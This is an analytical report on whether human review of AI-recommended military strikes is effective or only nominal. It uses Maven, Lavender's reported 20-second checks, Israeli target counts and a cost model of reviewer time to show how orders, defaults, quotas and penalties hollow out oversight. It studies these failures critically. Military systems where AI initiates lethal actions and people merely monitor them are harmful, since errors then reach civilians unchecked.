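# Human review and accountability in lethal decisions supported by automated systems

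## How an automated recommendation becomes a strike

Targeting is the military term for choosing what to attack, matching a weapon to it and checking the result. A target may be a person, a vehicle, a building or a communications network. Analysts, planners, lawyers and commanders take part in the choice, and software does a growing share of their work. A decision-support system gathers data from many sources and recommends targets or courses of action to the people who decide whether to use force.

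A human still approves each strike or can stop it, and armed forces emphasize this. Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of American forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) opens with his post, in which he also wrote that AI tools can turn hours or even days of work into seconds. Both statements can be true, but the value of the final decision then depends on what the person making it can find out and refuse in the time that remains. What that person could find out and refuse also bears on who should answer for a strike that kills the wrong people.

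### Maven Smart System

The best-known American decision-support system is Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the Department of Defense. It grew out of Project Maven, a video-analysis tool that operators experimented with and began using for targeting (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025, *Designing Lawful Military AI*). The present system combines data streams and intelligence reports that used to be in separate programs, and it uses computer vision (software that recognises objects in images) to help identify targets. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Once a person approves a target, Maven also sends the target data and the order to fire to an artillery unit, without anyone retyping them.

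*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Officials tied the growth to the war with Iran, in which the system helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Other countries have their own systems, including Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Lavender.

The usual example of the labour such software saves is the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where 20 people in 2022 did targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the output was the same, each target had a hundredth of the staff, though not necessarily a hundredth of the scrutiny, since much of the older work was clerical. Planners of air strikes have kept their target lists in spreadsheets and slides, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that mismatched versions can lead to civilian deaths or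 attacks on friendly troops. But people who handle a file sometimes notice errors in it, and far fewer people now do that work. There is little evidence on the net effect. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for the monitoring group Airwars, analysed early American use of the technology in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm.

### One recommendation, step by step

*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine on targeting, divides the process into six phases: the commander's guidance, target development, analysis of weapons and their effects, the commander's decision, the mission, and assessment. Staff often work on several phases at once. Other armed forces arrange the steps somewhat differently.

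Before any target exists, the commander issues guidance that sets priorities, specifies how certain an identification must be, and names the people who may validate targets or approve the target list on the commander's behalf. Everyone who later reviews a recommendation works within those rules.

Detection comes next. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways give an illustrative case in which analysts ask a system to find and rank targets in an area. The software combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles, and posts by nearby civilians about unusual military movement. It gives the analysts a ranked list that shows each entry's confidence level, sources and estimated harm to civilians. They can discard an entry, keep watching it or put it forward. They cannot easily look at the area as they would have seen it without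 the list, so Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such systems shape the decision before a human takes part in it.

Suppose the analysts nominate the concealed vehicles. Targeting specialists then build an electronic folder on the site, with the intelligence, the precise aimpoints and the legal information, and the site becomes a candidate target. At this stage outside intelligence agencies may vet it, checking whether the target really is what the folder describes. Vetting is optional. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets that the commander thinks are easy to mistake or likely to have a civilian use as well, because vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies. As a result, a wrong recommendation that looks ordinary is the least likely to get an outside check. Even when the agencies do vet a target and raise doubts, the commander does not have to follow their advice.

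Validation is a separate test in which a board, or a similar body, asks whether the candidate serves the commander's objectives and whether an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the force's own orders on when it may fire. The board can keep a candidate off the target list or admit it with restrictions. Staff also maintain a no-strike list of hospitals, schools, religious sites and other protected places. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, validation continues after a target is listed, until the strike takes place or the target is dropped from consideration. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution commanders that removing one target may make the entire list ineffective, because planners choose targets for their combined effect.

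Trained staff then estimate collateral damage, the expected harm to civilians and their property, for each suitable weapon. They cannot veto a strike, but a high estimate can send the decision to a higher authority, in some cases the Secretary of Defense or the President. Doctrine forbids basing the decision on the estimate alone. In the case Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe, new intelligence suggests the target is about to move. The analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft already overhead. The system proposes a munition with a larger blast radius and revises its estimate of the harm.

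A military lawyer, called a judge advocate in American usage, advises on whether the attack would be lawful. The lawyer sees the folder, the proposed weapon and the estimate, and can object, ask for more information or recommend refusal. The commander decides, and may approve, reject or change the list of targets. By then the commander normally sees a briefing that summarises the plan, several steps removed from the intercepts and images that prompted it. If an early mistake has passed into the folder, the briefing will repeat it.

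Once a strike is approved, the order goes to a unit, whose planners and crew make the last checks. They confirm the target's identity and location, watch for changes on the ground, and can ask for the strike to be cancelled. How much they can learn at this point varies considerably. A crew may see a lorry drive into view but have no way to tell whether the building behind it is still used for the purpose recorded in the target folder.

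After the strike, analysts assess the damage, the weapon's performance and any harm to civilians, and may recommend a second attack. Their findings come too late to stop the strike but could correct later recommendations. Analysts first check whether the weapon hit the chosen target and what it did there, so a bomb that destroys the wrong building as planned will pass that check. Unless somebody also asks whether the target was the right choice, the reviewers who let the error through will not learn of it.

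### Prepared targets and targets that appear

The time available for these checks depends on how the target enters the process. Deliberate targeting covers targets that staff know about in advance and either schedule for attack or hold ready for attack on call. Dynamic targeting covers targets that appear, or become urgent, too late for the current plan. The U.S. Air Force warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with moving ones, since a building can become urgent and planners can schedule an attack on a convoy.

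The deliberate targeting cycle for air strikes lasts 72 hours. Target development takes about 24 of those hours, and most of the rest is spent matching weapons to aircraft and arranging crews, refuelling, radio frequencies and other details. Software could therefore shorten the cycle without cutting into review, but it would leave less time in which someone might raise a doubt.

Dynamic targeting usually happens within the current 24 hours. Staff follow a shorter sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Fixing a target means establishing its identity and exact position, and the "target" step includes validation, the harm estimate and the approval. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same rigour as in deliberate targeting but concede that staff may know these targets in less detail. Where one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapons, its crew may complete nearly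 the whole sequence with much briefer coordination.

Deliberate targets get more review than targets that have just appeared, but the intelligence behind them can be older. Under the planners' timeline, the prioritised list closes about 36 hours before the day of the attacks begins. By the end of that day the list is about 60 hours old, and the intelligence it is based on may be far older. The Joint Chiefs advise giving intelligence agencies another chance to raise concerns if considerable time has passed since validation. When a target has just appeared, the information is fresh but hard to check before the chance to strike is gone.

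### In the loop and on the loop

A decision-support system differs from an autonomous weapon, which by the Pentagon's definition can choose targets and attack them with no more input from its operator after someone has switched it on. The definition, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that operators can watch and override. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something prevents it. The same mistake by a decision-support system leads to an attack only if a person accepts the output and acts on it, as Blanchard and Bruun (2025) explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*.

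A person who must approve each action before it happens is commonly said to be *in the loop*, while one who supervises as the machine acts and can intervene is *on the loop*. The American Patriot air-defence system allows both. It has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire at a target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires unless the operator stops it.

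Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy has no rule requiring a human in the loop, though officials and commentators often cite one. The governing text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not to software that only recommends targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute this gap to a flawed assumption that such software leaves human judgment intact. An update of the directive was pending in July 2026, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* complained that people in the debate routinely conflate the directive's terms.

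The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" don't measure how well a person supervises the system. A person in the loop who approves whatever appears on the screen may prevent fewer wrongful deaths than a person on the loop with a good view and a working stop button.

### Effective and nominal review

Review means the checks a person makes on a recommendation before approving it, rejecting it or sending it back. For a strike, the reviewer has to establish whether this is the right person or building, whether the information is current, whether the target is lawful, and who else the attack will harm. A confidence score for the identification addresses only the first of these questions, and a recommendation can pass one check and fail another. An analyst may have the right address for a headquarters that moved out last year, or may correctly identify a fighter who is at home with his family.

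A reviewer needs time to examine the recommendation. He or she also needs information from other sources, because the system's confidence level and summary will repeat any error behind the recommendation. A second sensor, the original intercept or an analyst who knows the district can provide a check. The reviewer must also understand the subject and how the software tends to fail, and must have the authority to refuse, with a real prospect that the refusal will stand. Assaad and Dorsey insist that people keep the power to question or override a recommendation, particularly when time is short.

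Review can be effective under these conditions, meaning that it finds and stops a substantial share of wrong recommendations. Review is nominal when the person approving a recommendation lacks the time, information or authority to find and stop an error. Blanchard and Bruun describe this person as a "passive approver" of what the system proposes.

Careful review and approval without review can be hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose 5 of 100 recommendations are wrong. A perfect reviewer approves 95 and stops every error, while a reviewer who never looks approves all 100 and stops none, so their approval rates differ by only five points. A high rejection rate does not prove much either, since a reviewer who rejects 5 at random will stop only 0.25 errors on average. Reviewers are better judged by the share of wrong recommendations they stop, which can be calculated only by finding out afterwards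 which recommendations were wrong.

### Operators, commanders and engineers

Responsibility for a wrongful killing may fall on operators and commanders. Operators work with the system's output before a strike. They include the analyst who picks an entry from the ranked list and the officer who checks the folder. They are closest to the error but often have the least say over how long they can spend on each review. Commanders approve strikes or set the rules under which others approve them. They decide how many reviewers there are, how certain an identification must be and what happens to someone who delays the process. They keep the legal duty to verify targets whatever software they use.

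Engineers in the armed forces or at a company design, train, test, configure and maintain the system. Months or years before the strike, they choose which data the software takes in, what it counts as a likely target, and whether the reviewer can open the original image or sees only a score. Some work outside the main contractor. Maven has reportedly incorporated Claude, a general-purpose language model from Anthropic, whose developers did not build it for any particular target list. Soldiers in the XVIII Airborne Corps developed their tools alongside software engineers, and systems of this kind let users build their own displays and reorder the checks. An officer who does that is both an operator and something like an engineer.

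## Instructions to accept the system's output

A reviewer may approve a wrong recommendation because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, or because the rules require it. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) treat over-reliance mainly as human error, except where standard procedures tell operators to carry out recommendations "without critical thinking". Training may help someone who trusts the software too much, but even a well-trained analyst under orders to accept its output can only obey or disobey.

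Such an instruction shifts the burden of proof from those who recommend a target to those who doubt it, and this burden determines the outcome when nobody can establish the facts. In the American process described above, staff must build a folder to support the recommendation, and a board can keep the target off the list if it finds the folder unconvincing. Under an instruction to accept the output, the target stays on the list unless someone can show that it is wrong, so a reviewer who has learned nothing either way must approve it.

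Suppose a reviewer receives 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. In the time available, the reviewer can establish the facts in 40 cases, including 4 of the errors, and learns nothing useful about the other 60. The reviewer stops those 4 errors whether the rule requires confirmation to approve a strike or evidence of error to reject one. If the rule requires confirmation, the other 60 recommendations, 54 sound and 6 wrong, go back for more work. If it requires evidence of error, all 60 go ahead. A commander who switches from the first rule to the second gains 54 strikes on sound targets and accepts 6 on wrong ones, with no change in the software or the reviewer.

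### Forms of the instruction

The simplest such instruction is an explicit order to treat the system's output as correct. This order can discourage checking without forbidding it. Once a commander removes the duty to check, an analyst who still checks has no backing and may have to account for the delay.

A standing approval covers a whole class of outputs in advance. For example, a commander might approve strikes on every member of an armed group below a certain rank, leaving the analyst to decide only whether a particular man belongs to the group. If the software also makes that classification, the analyst has nothing left to decide. Anyone who doubts one name must reopen a senior officer's decision about all of them.

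Commanders can also set a score above which recommendations need no further checking. The score reflects only what the software measures, so this rule may be less cautious than it seems, even though only the strongest recommendations pass. *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation, describes a program that Israeli analysts used before a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The analysts estimated how many people were in a district from the phones connecting to a nearby mast, then divided that by the number who normally lived there. If a building's estimated occupancy was 25% or less, the program showed a green light and the analysts could pass the building to a commander for a decision.

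In a district of 10,000 residents, an estimate that 2,000 people were present would give a figure of 20% and a green light. If the method had missed half of those present, because children had no phones and other phones were switched off, the true figure would be 40%. Human Rights Watch (2024) raised a similar objection, adding that Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza and that people had trouble charging their phones. The commander still decided whether to bomb, but an analyst who suspected that a building was full had to argue against a green light.

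A checklist can have the same effect if it omits an important check. For example, it might require an analyst to confirm that a phone number matches the file and that the phone is at the address, but not who is carrying it. The analyst could answer both questions truthfully and still approve an attack on the wrong man. The form has no place to record doubt about who is carrying the phone, and the completed form looks the same as one for a correctly identified target.

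An interface can make approval the default without anyone giving an order, as the Patriot's auto-fire mode does. A milder version might require one click to approve a recommendation and a written reason to reject it. Concealing the source of a recommendation also makes it harder to doubt. According to The Washington Post, Israeli analysts could double-click to see the information behind a prediction, but the reports that reached senior commanders did not show whether an algorithm or a person had produced a finding. A commander who wanted to treat the algorithm's findings more warily could not identify them. Training can also teach operators to accept a system's output, as it did among some Patriot crews.

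### The reported instruction on Lavender

The best-known allegation of this kind concerns Lavender, an Israeli system used to identify members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), a report for +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and had direct experience of AI-generated targets.

By their account, the army needed the software because its policy had changed. In earlier wars, it had allowed strikes on people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer first had to gather evidence of the target's role, find the address and establish when the target was there, which was feasible for a few dozen people. After Hamas led the attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, regardless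 of rank. It had not routinely tracked junior members before the war and did not know who they were.

Lavender, which supplied the names, rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Its developers had trained it on data about known operatives. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing phones or addresses could raise a person's rating. Anyone rated highly enough became a potential target. Four of the officers said the list reached about 37,000 people, most of them supposed junior members.

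At first the army used the ratings only as an aid. The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that the system was right about 90% of them. The army then gave general approval for using the lists, and from then on it in effect told officers to treat an identification by Lavender as an order. They did not have to find out why the system had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence.

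The only remaining check on the person's identity was for an analyst to confirm that the target was male, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings and a woman's name was probably a mistake. Listening to the person's voice was enough. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said, "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage". He described himself as having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Collateral damage still had to be examined, but two officers said the army had decided in advance that it could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative. That would amount to a second standing approval, covering the people around the target.

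Software then tracked the people on the list. One program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted a targeting officer when a listed person entered the family home, and the officer marked the house for bombing. The officers described no step requiring anyone to recheck whether the person belonged on the list.

What the analyst checked matters more than how long the check took, although the 20 seconds became the most quoted detail of the report. Even a ten-minute check would establish little if it confirmed only that the target was male. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. The check would catch a phone that had passed to a wife, but not one that had passed to another man.

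B. also said that he did dozens of these checks a day. Fifty checks at 20 seconds each take less than 17 minutes, so the instruction seems to have limited his review more than the number of names did, though he may have had much other work.

He preferred the machine because everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October, he said, and he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". A grieving analyst may well make worse identifications than software does, which is a reason not to let the analyst add names. It is a poor reason to drop the second check, because if the software and the analyst must both agree before a strike, the analyst can only remove names from the list. Another officer gave a more practical defence, saying the army did not want to use manpower on junior militants and was willing to accept some mistaken attacks.

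### What the 90% figure can show

If 90% of 37,000 names were right, 3,700 were wrong, though sampling error would make that number somewhat uncertain. If the staff had checked 400 names and found 360 correct, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 87% to 93%, which implies between 2,600 and 4,800 wrong names on the full list. A larger sample would narrow the range. The calculation also assumes that the staff drew their sample from the same list the army went on to use and judged each name correctly.

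The list changed. B. said that on days without enough targets the army attacked at a lower threshold, and that under broader definitions the system flagged police officers and civil defence workers. If the ratings are informative, names with lower ratings should be wrong more often. Suppose the staff took their sample from a list of 20,000 names, of which 2,000 were wrong. The 90% figure would be correct for that list. But if a lower threshold then added 17,000 names and 30% of those were wrong, the full list would contain 7,100 errors, or 19%.

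The result also depends on what the staff counted as correct. They reportedly checked whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which ran a government as well as an armed wing. A source who had worked with the military data science team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. He said this made the system more likely to pick out civilians. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some of these civilians as correct identifications.

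A strike can hit the wrong person even when the name is correct. The sample was used to check affiliation, so it did not cover errors in the tracking that came later. If 90% of names were right and 90% of the tracked phones were still with their owners, only 81% of alerts would concern a genuine member, assuming the two kinds of error were unrelated. The officers also told Abraham that bombs had sometimes hit houses when the target was not inside.

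The officers said Lavender tended to misidentify militants' relatives, police and civil defence workers, people who shared an operative's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to an operative. The 10% error rate was an average, so the chance of error could be far higher for people in these groups and far lower for others. A commander with few analysts could have sent only the names at higher risk of error for a full check, but the instruction the officers described did not separate these names from the rest.

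The figure is also sensitive to small changes, because the system rated nearly all of Gaza's roughly 2.3 million residents. A list with 3,700 wrong names would mean that the system wrongly listed only about one resident in 620. If that rate doubled and the number of correct names stayed the same, 7,400 of the 40,700 names on the list would be wrong, or 18%.

Despite these limits, the sample gave commanders a rough forecast of how many people the policy would wrongly mark for attack, though it did not help analysts identify them. One officer said the army treated mistakes "statistically", so that even without knowing whether the machine was right in a given case, "you know that statistically it's fine". If the account is accurate, the army foresaw errors on this scale before it dropped the checks. Whether an order to proceed on that basis can be lawful is a separate question.

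### The Israeli denial and the later accounts

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the story. In its April 2024 reply to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. A longer statement from the IDF (2024), updated in October 2026, adds that an authorised intelligence officer must approve the analyst's identification and that an operational commander decides whether to strike. It also says that inclusion in the database cannot by itself make someone a target, and that each strike requires a separate assessment of expected harm to civilians.

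The IDF and Abraham's sources disagree first about what Lavender is, and the evidence favours the sources. The IDF told the Guardian that it has no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. But Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by the head of the data science centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The speaker described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, though he also stressed that people make the decisions. Three people familiar with the systems later told The Washington Post that Lavender scores each person's likelihood of being a militant.

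There is less evidence about how officers used the scores. Abraham's sources are anonymous, the figure of 20 seconds comes from one of them, and his account of the general approval rests on testimony rather than a written order. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, concedes that outsiders cannot fully judge such claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems. The military's statements have a different weakness, because they mostly describe what its directives require, and officers can break those directives or commanders can relax them.

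Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, suggests on these grounds that both sides may be telling the truth, the IDF about how the process is meant to work and the officers about what happened in the first weeks. He adds that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20 seconds, which is weak evidence. He also cites the pace of the bombing, about 36 targets an hour over the first 100 hours. That pace suggests haste, but those hours came well before the reported approval of Lavender's lists, so they can't confirm what analysts did with the lists afterwards.

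Cox, a former American military lawyer, replied beneath the article that Elliott had relied far too readily on unnamed sources. Cox also argued that a lawyer need not see every target file, especially in large-scale combat. But he had reviewed thousands of files himself, and said that his concerns had several times averted strikes that would have killed civilians. His experience shows how much can depend on a reviewer who has the expertise to spot a problem and is free to raise it.

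The Washington Post's investigation is stronger evidence because it draws on more than a dozen people and describes more varied practices. Analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel, a related system. Two people said that before the war, a Lavender prediction needed support from two pieces of human-derived intelligence. The requirement fell to one at the outset of the war. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating the prediction, and another person said that sometimes the only check was that the target was male.

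Those cuts might let many more wrong names through. For example, if 100 of 1,000 names are wrong and a human source would mistakenly support a fifth of the wrong ones, 4 wrong names would survive a requirement for two independent sources. With one source 20 would survive, and with none all 100 would. The true proportions are unknown, and each extra requirement would also delay some correct names. But cutting the requirement from two sources to one changes the rule itself, so an analyst in this example could follow the procedure exactly and still let through five times as many errors.

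Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation for a different conclusion, writing in a footnote that the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect" and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted. The investigation partly supports them. The shortest vetting time it gives is nine times B.'s 20 seconds, so his practice was probably not universal. But it also describes periods when analysts checked only the target's sex, which takes seconds.

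Their point about commanders is also consistent with Abraham's report, because his sources described an error rate that the army knew about and accepted. If commanders decided that 90% accuracy was good enough for junior targets, a 20-second check is one way of carrying out that decision. On present evidence, the Israeli military probably relaxed its requirements early in the war, and some units then stopped corroborating targets altogether. It is not publicly known how many units did so, for how long or on whose orders.

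### The American doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, but the 2018 edition remains the only public one. Bloomberg reported on the revised document that June. According to a summary of that report in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), a human operator initiates each action under the existing rules, while the revision envisages systems in which AI could start certain steps under a person's supervision.

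Other summaries give more of the wording. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), an article on a software company's blog, quotes the phrase "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (Sputnik, 2026), from a Russian state news agency, describes a transition to such systems as possible and adds that the speed of future wars and the progress of America's adversaries in AI might require fully autonomous systems.

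Wondrasek treats the change as already in force and concludes that commanders have moved from initiating strikes to monitoring them, while the other two summaries describe a future possibility. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. A representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the revision came from several years of work and drew on lessons from past operations.

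The effect on human review depends on what counts as an "action". Software that sends a drone back for another look, or opens a folder on a possible target, could save time and even improve review. Software that adds a name to the target list, or passes an order to a unit unless somebody objects, would make approval the default. The action would then go ahead if the monitor noticed nothing wrong or was looking at another screen. The published accounts do not make clear which kind of action the doctrine means. The retired general David Deptula told Task & Purpose that the most important question is whether AI supports or controls the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it. A system that starts actions and leaves people to stop them is hard to place in either category.

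American policy is firmer on nuclear weapons. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) points out that the White House forbids agencies to use AI in a way that removes the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Outside the nuclear field, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

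The revised doctrine also contains a warning, which Wondrasek quotes, against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". Commanders will also face pressure in the other direction. In a memo a month before the Pentagon approved the doctrine, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg set out plans to accelerate AI-enabled decision-making, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

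The quoted warning, read literally, requires only that an overseer be present. B. would have met that standard, since he approved each target himself. The published accounts do not show whether the doctrine guarantees monitors the time, outside information and authority they need for effective review.

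## Quotas, time limits and penalties for slow review

A commander can discourage careful review without ever ordering anyone to accept the software's output. He can count the targets each analyst produces, complain about delays, or send recommendations faster than anyone can read them. The analysts remain free to reject any recommendation, but each extra minute of checking, and perhaps each rejection, counts against them.

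### How the pressure reaches reviewers

The best evidence of pressure to produce targets comes from Israel. +972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'*, published in November 2023, draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. One had worked in the Targets Administrative Division, a unit of several hundred people that the army created in 2019 to produce targets faster with AI. This source said that staff worked from a checklist and had no time to examine a target in depth, and added that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". No fixed number that analysts had to reach has become public, so this was strictly a count rather than a quota. Even a count discourages checking, because a candidate dropped after an hour's work adds nothing to the total and a doubtful one that goes forward adds as much as a good one.

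B., the officer who described 20-second checks on Lavender's output, also told Abraham that superiors kept demanding more targets and shouted at his unit. Another officer told +972 Magazine that the army sometimes bombed based on a rough phone location to save time, though a little more work would have given a more accurate one.

The army had a reason to push its analysts. Intelligence officers said the air force had run out of targets of military value in earlier wars, after ten days in 2021 and three weeks in 2014, while striking 100 to 200 a day. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the new AI system produced 100 targets a day in 2021, compared with the 50 a year the army had at times found in Gaza. The IDF told the magazine that it attacks military targets and follows international law. It had earlier said that the Gospel, its system for recommending buildings and other sites,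 produces targets quickly by improving the intelligence behind them. The IDF did not say in either statement how it assessed the people in the division.

American commanders have set goals for speed. In 2000 General John Jumper, then head of Air Combat Command, wanted to destroy newly found targets within "single-digit minutes", according to Vision of Humanity (2026), a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, whose agency ran part of the Maven programme, told a conference in May 2025 that in an exercise one targeting cell had cut the time from detection to attack from hours to minutes. He also described an Army goal of 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

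Vision of Humanity works the goal out as one decision every 3.6 seconds and says Admiral Cooper's remark about hours becoming seconds seems to confirm that the military has reached it. Cooper did not give a number of decisions. The 3.6 seconds also applies only if one person makes every decision, and 20 people sharing the work would have 72 seconds for each. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how the XVIII Airborne Corps developed Maven, makes clear that the goal covers dismissing targets as well as choosing them, so rejecting a bad target counts as much as approving a good one. The goal presses people to decide quickly without favouring either answer, whereas the Israeli count rewarded both speed and approval.

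A queue can put pressure on reviewers even when no one has set them a goal. Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, compare reviewers to workers on a conveyor belt they cannot slow down. They expect these reviewers to improvise. Reviewers may bundle so many recommendations into one approval that they no longer know what they are approving, or defer to the software without doing the required checks. They may also change the software's settings without permission, for example by cutting the information on the screen or letting it handle more cases alone.

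This forecast is based on psychology, with little evidence from actual targeting. Its example of deference is B.'s 20-second reviews, but the reported instruction to accept Lavender's output explains them at least as well. The journalist Katrina Manson has described a closer case, an American artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept". According to GZERO Media (2026), he could see little about why the machine had flagged each target.

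Some systems act unless a person stops them in time. The Patriot does this in auto-fire mode, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the Navy's Aegis air-defence system can also engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switch on its automatic mode. In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) regards automated air defence as the closest precedent for AI in targeting but stresses that it works within narrow limits that people set in advance. No public document shows a comparable deadline for strikes recommended by decision-support software, although the revised American doctrine would allow one.

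Reprimands and damaged careers are harder to document. An officer with a reputation for causing delays may get a worse report or a duller posting, but outsiders seldom see the report or learn why the officer was posted there. No armed force appears to have published a rule that penalises a reviewer for taking too long over a strike, and the Israeli officers did not describe a written one. This is weak evidence that no such rule exists, because armed forces classify much of the relevant paperwork. A superior can also punish delay without writing anything down.

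### A model of the reviewer's choice

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how this kind of pressure could change what a reviewer does even if the software and the rules stay the same.

Suppose a share *e* of recommendations is wrong. A reviewer who examines a wrong recommendation for *t* seconds finds the error with probability 1 − exp(−*kt*), where *k* measures how quickly errors come to light. Each second costs the reviewer *c*, which might stand for a superior's impatience or a poor place in the unit's figures. An approved error costs the reviewer *L* if someone traces it back, which happens with probability *r*. For each recommendation, the reviewer's expected cost is

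*ct* + *e·r·L*·exp(−*kt*)

The first term grows steadily as the reviewer keeps looking. The second shrinks, fast at first and then slowly, as it becomes likelier that any error would already have come to light. Another second is worth spending only while it reduces the second term by more than *c*. The reviewer's total cost is therefore lowest at

*t*\* = (1/*k*) ln(*k·e·r·L*/*c*)

If this number is negative, the reviewer does best not to look at all.

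With *e* = 0.1, *k* = 0.05 and *rL* = 1,000, a reviewer who spends 14 seconds on each recommendation finds about half of the errors. If *c* = 1, the reviewer spends about 32 seconds on each recommendation and misses 20 errors per 1,000 recommendations. If superiors penalize delay four times as heavily, so that *c* = 4, the time falls to about 4.5 seconds and the missed errors rise to 80. At *c* = 5, the reviewer stops checking and approves all 100 errors. A batch of 1,000 recommendations takes almost nine hours at *c* = 1 and about 75 minutes at *c* = 4, so a commander who looked only at output would see a large improvement.

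The result depends on the ratio of *c* to *rL*, so weak accountability has the same effect as impatience. A command that never complains about delay but traces only a quarter as many wrongful strikes back to their reviewers will also get 4.5 seconds of review and 80 missed errors.

Better software may not help either. At the reviewer's chosen time, the share of recommendations that are both wrong and approved is *c*/(*k·r·L*), which does not depend on the software's error rate, *e*. If engineers halve that rate to 5% while *c* stays at 1, the reviewer looks for 18 seconds instead of 32 and still approves 20 wrong recommendations per 1,000. That number falls only when the error rate drops below 2%, at which point the reviewer no longer checks at all.

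The 10% in the example matches the error rate Israeli staff reportedly found in their sample of Lavender's names, but is not typical of such systems. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports that in American military tests, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts about 84%. Neither figure measures the share of wrong targets among the recommendations that reach a reviewer.

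A penalty for rejecting targets works separately from a penalty on time. Suppose the reviewer has finished looking and puts the probability that the target is wrong at *q*. Approval has an expected loss of *q·r·L*, and rejection carries a penalty of *P*, so the reviewer rejects only if *q* > *P*/(*rL*). With *rL* still at 1,000, that threshold is 20% for a penalty of 200 and 60% for a penalty of 600. An analyst who sees a 40% chance that a phone has changed hands will reject the target under the lower penalty and approve it under the higher one. More review time would change the decision only if it turned up new information.

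If a commander lifts the time pressure but still punishes rejections, reviewers will form doubts and keep them to themselves. If the commander protects people who reject targets but keeps pressing them for speed, they will be willing to stop a bad target but will seldom find one. A minimum review time would address only the time pressure.

The two penalties can also compound. If superiors punish even rejections that prove correct, finding an error saves the reviewer only *rL* − *P*, so the reviewer has less reason to look for one. With *c* = 1 and *P* = 600, the reviewer spends about 14 seconds on each recommendation and misses 50 errors per 1,000, although the penalty for time is no higher than in the first example.

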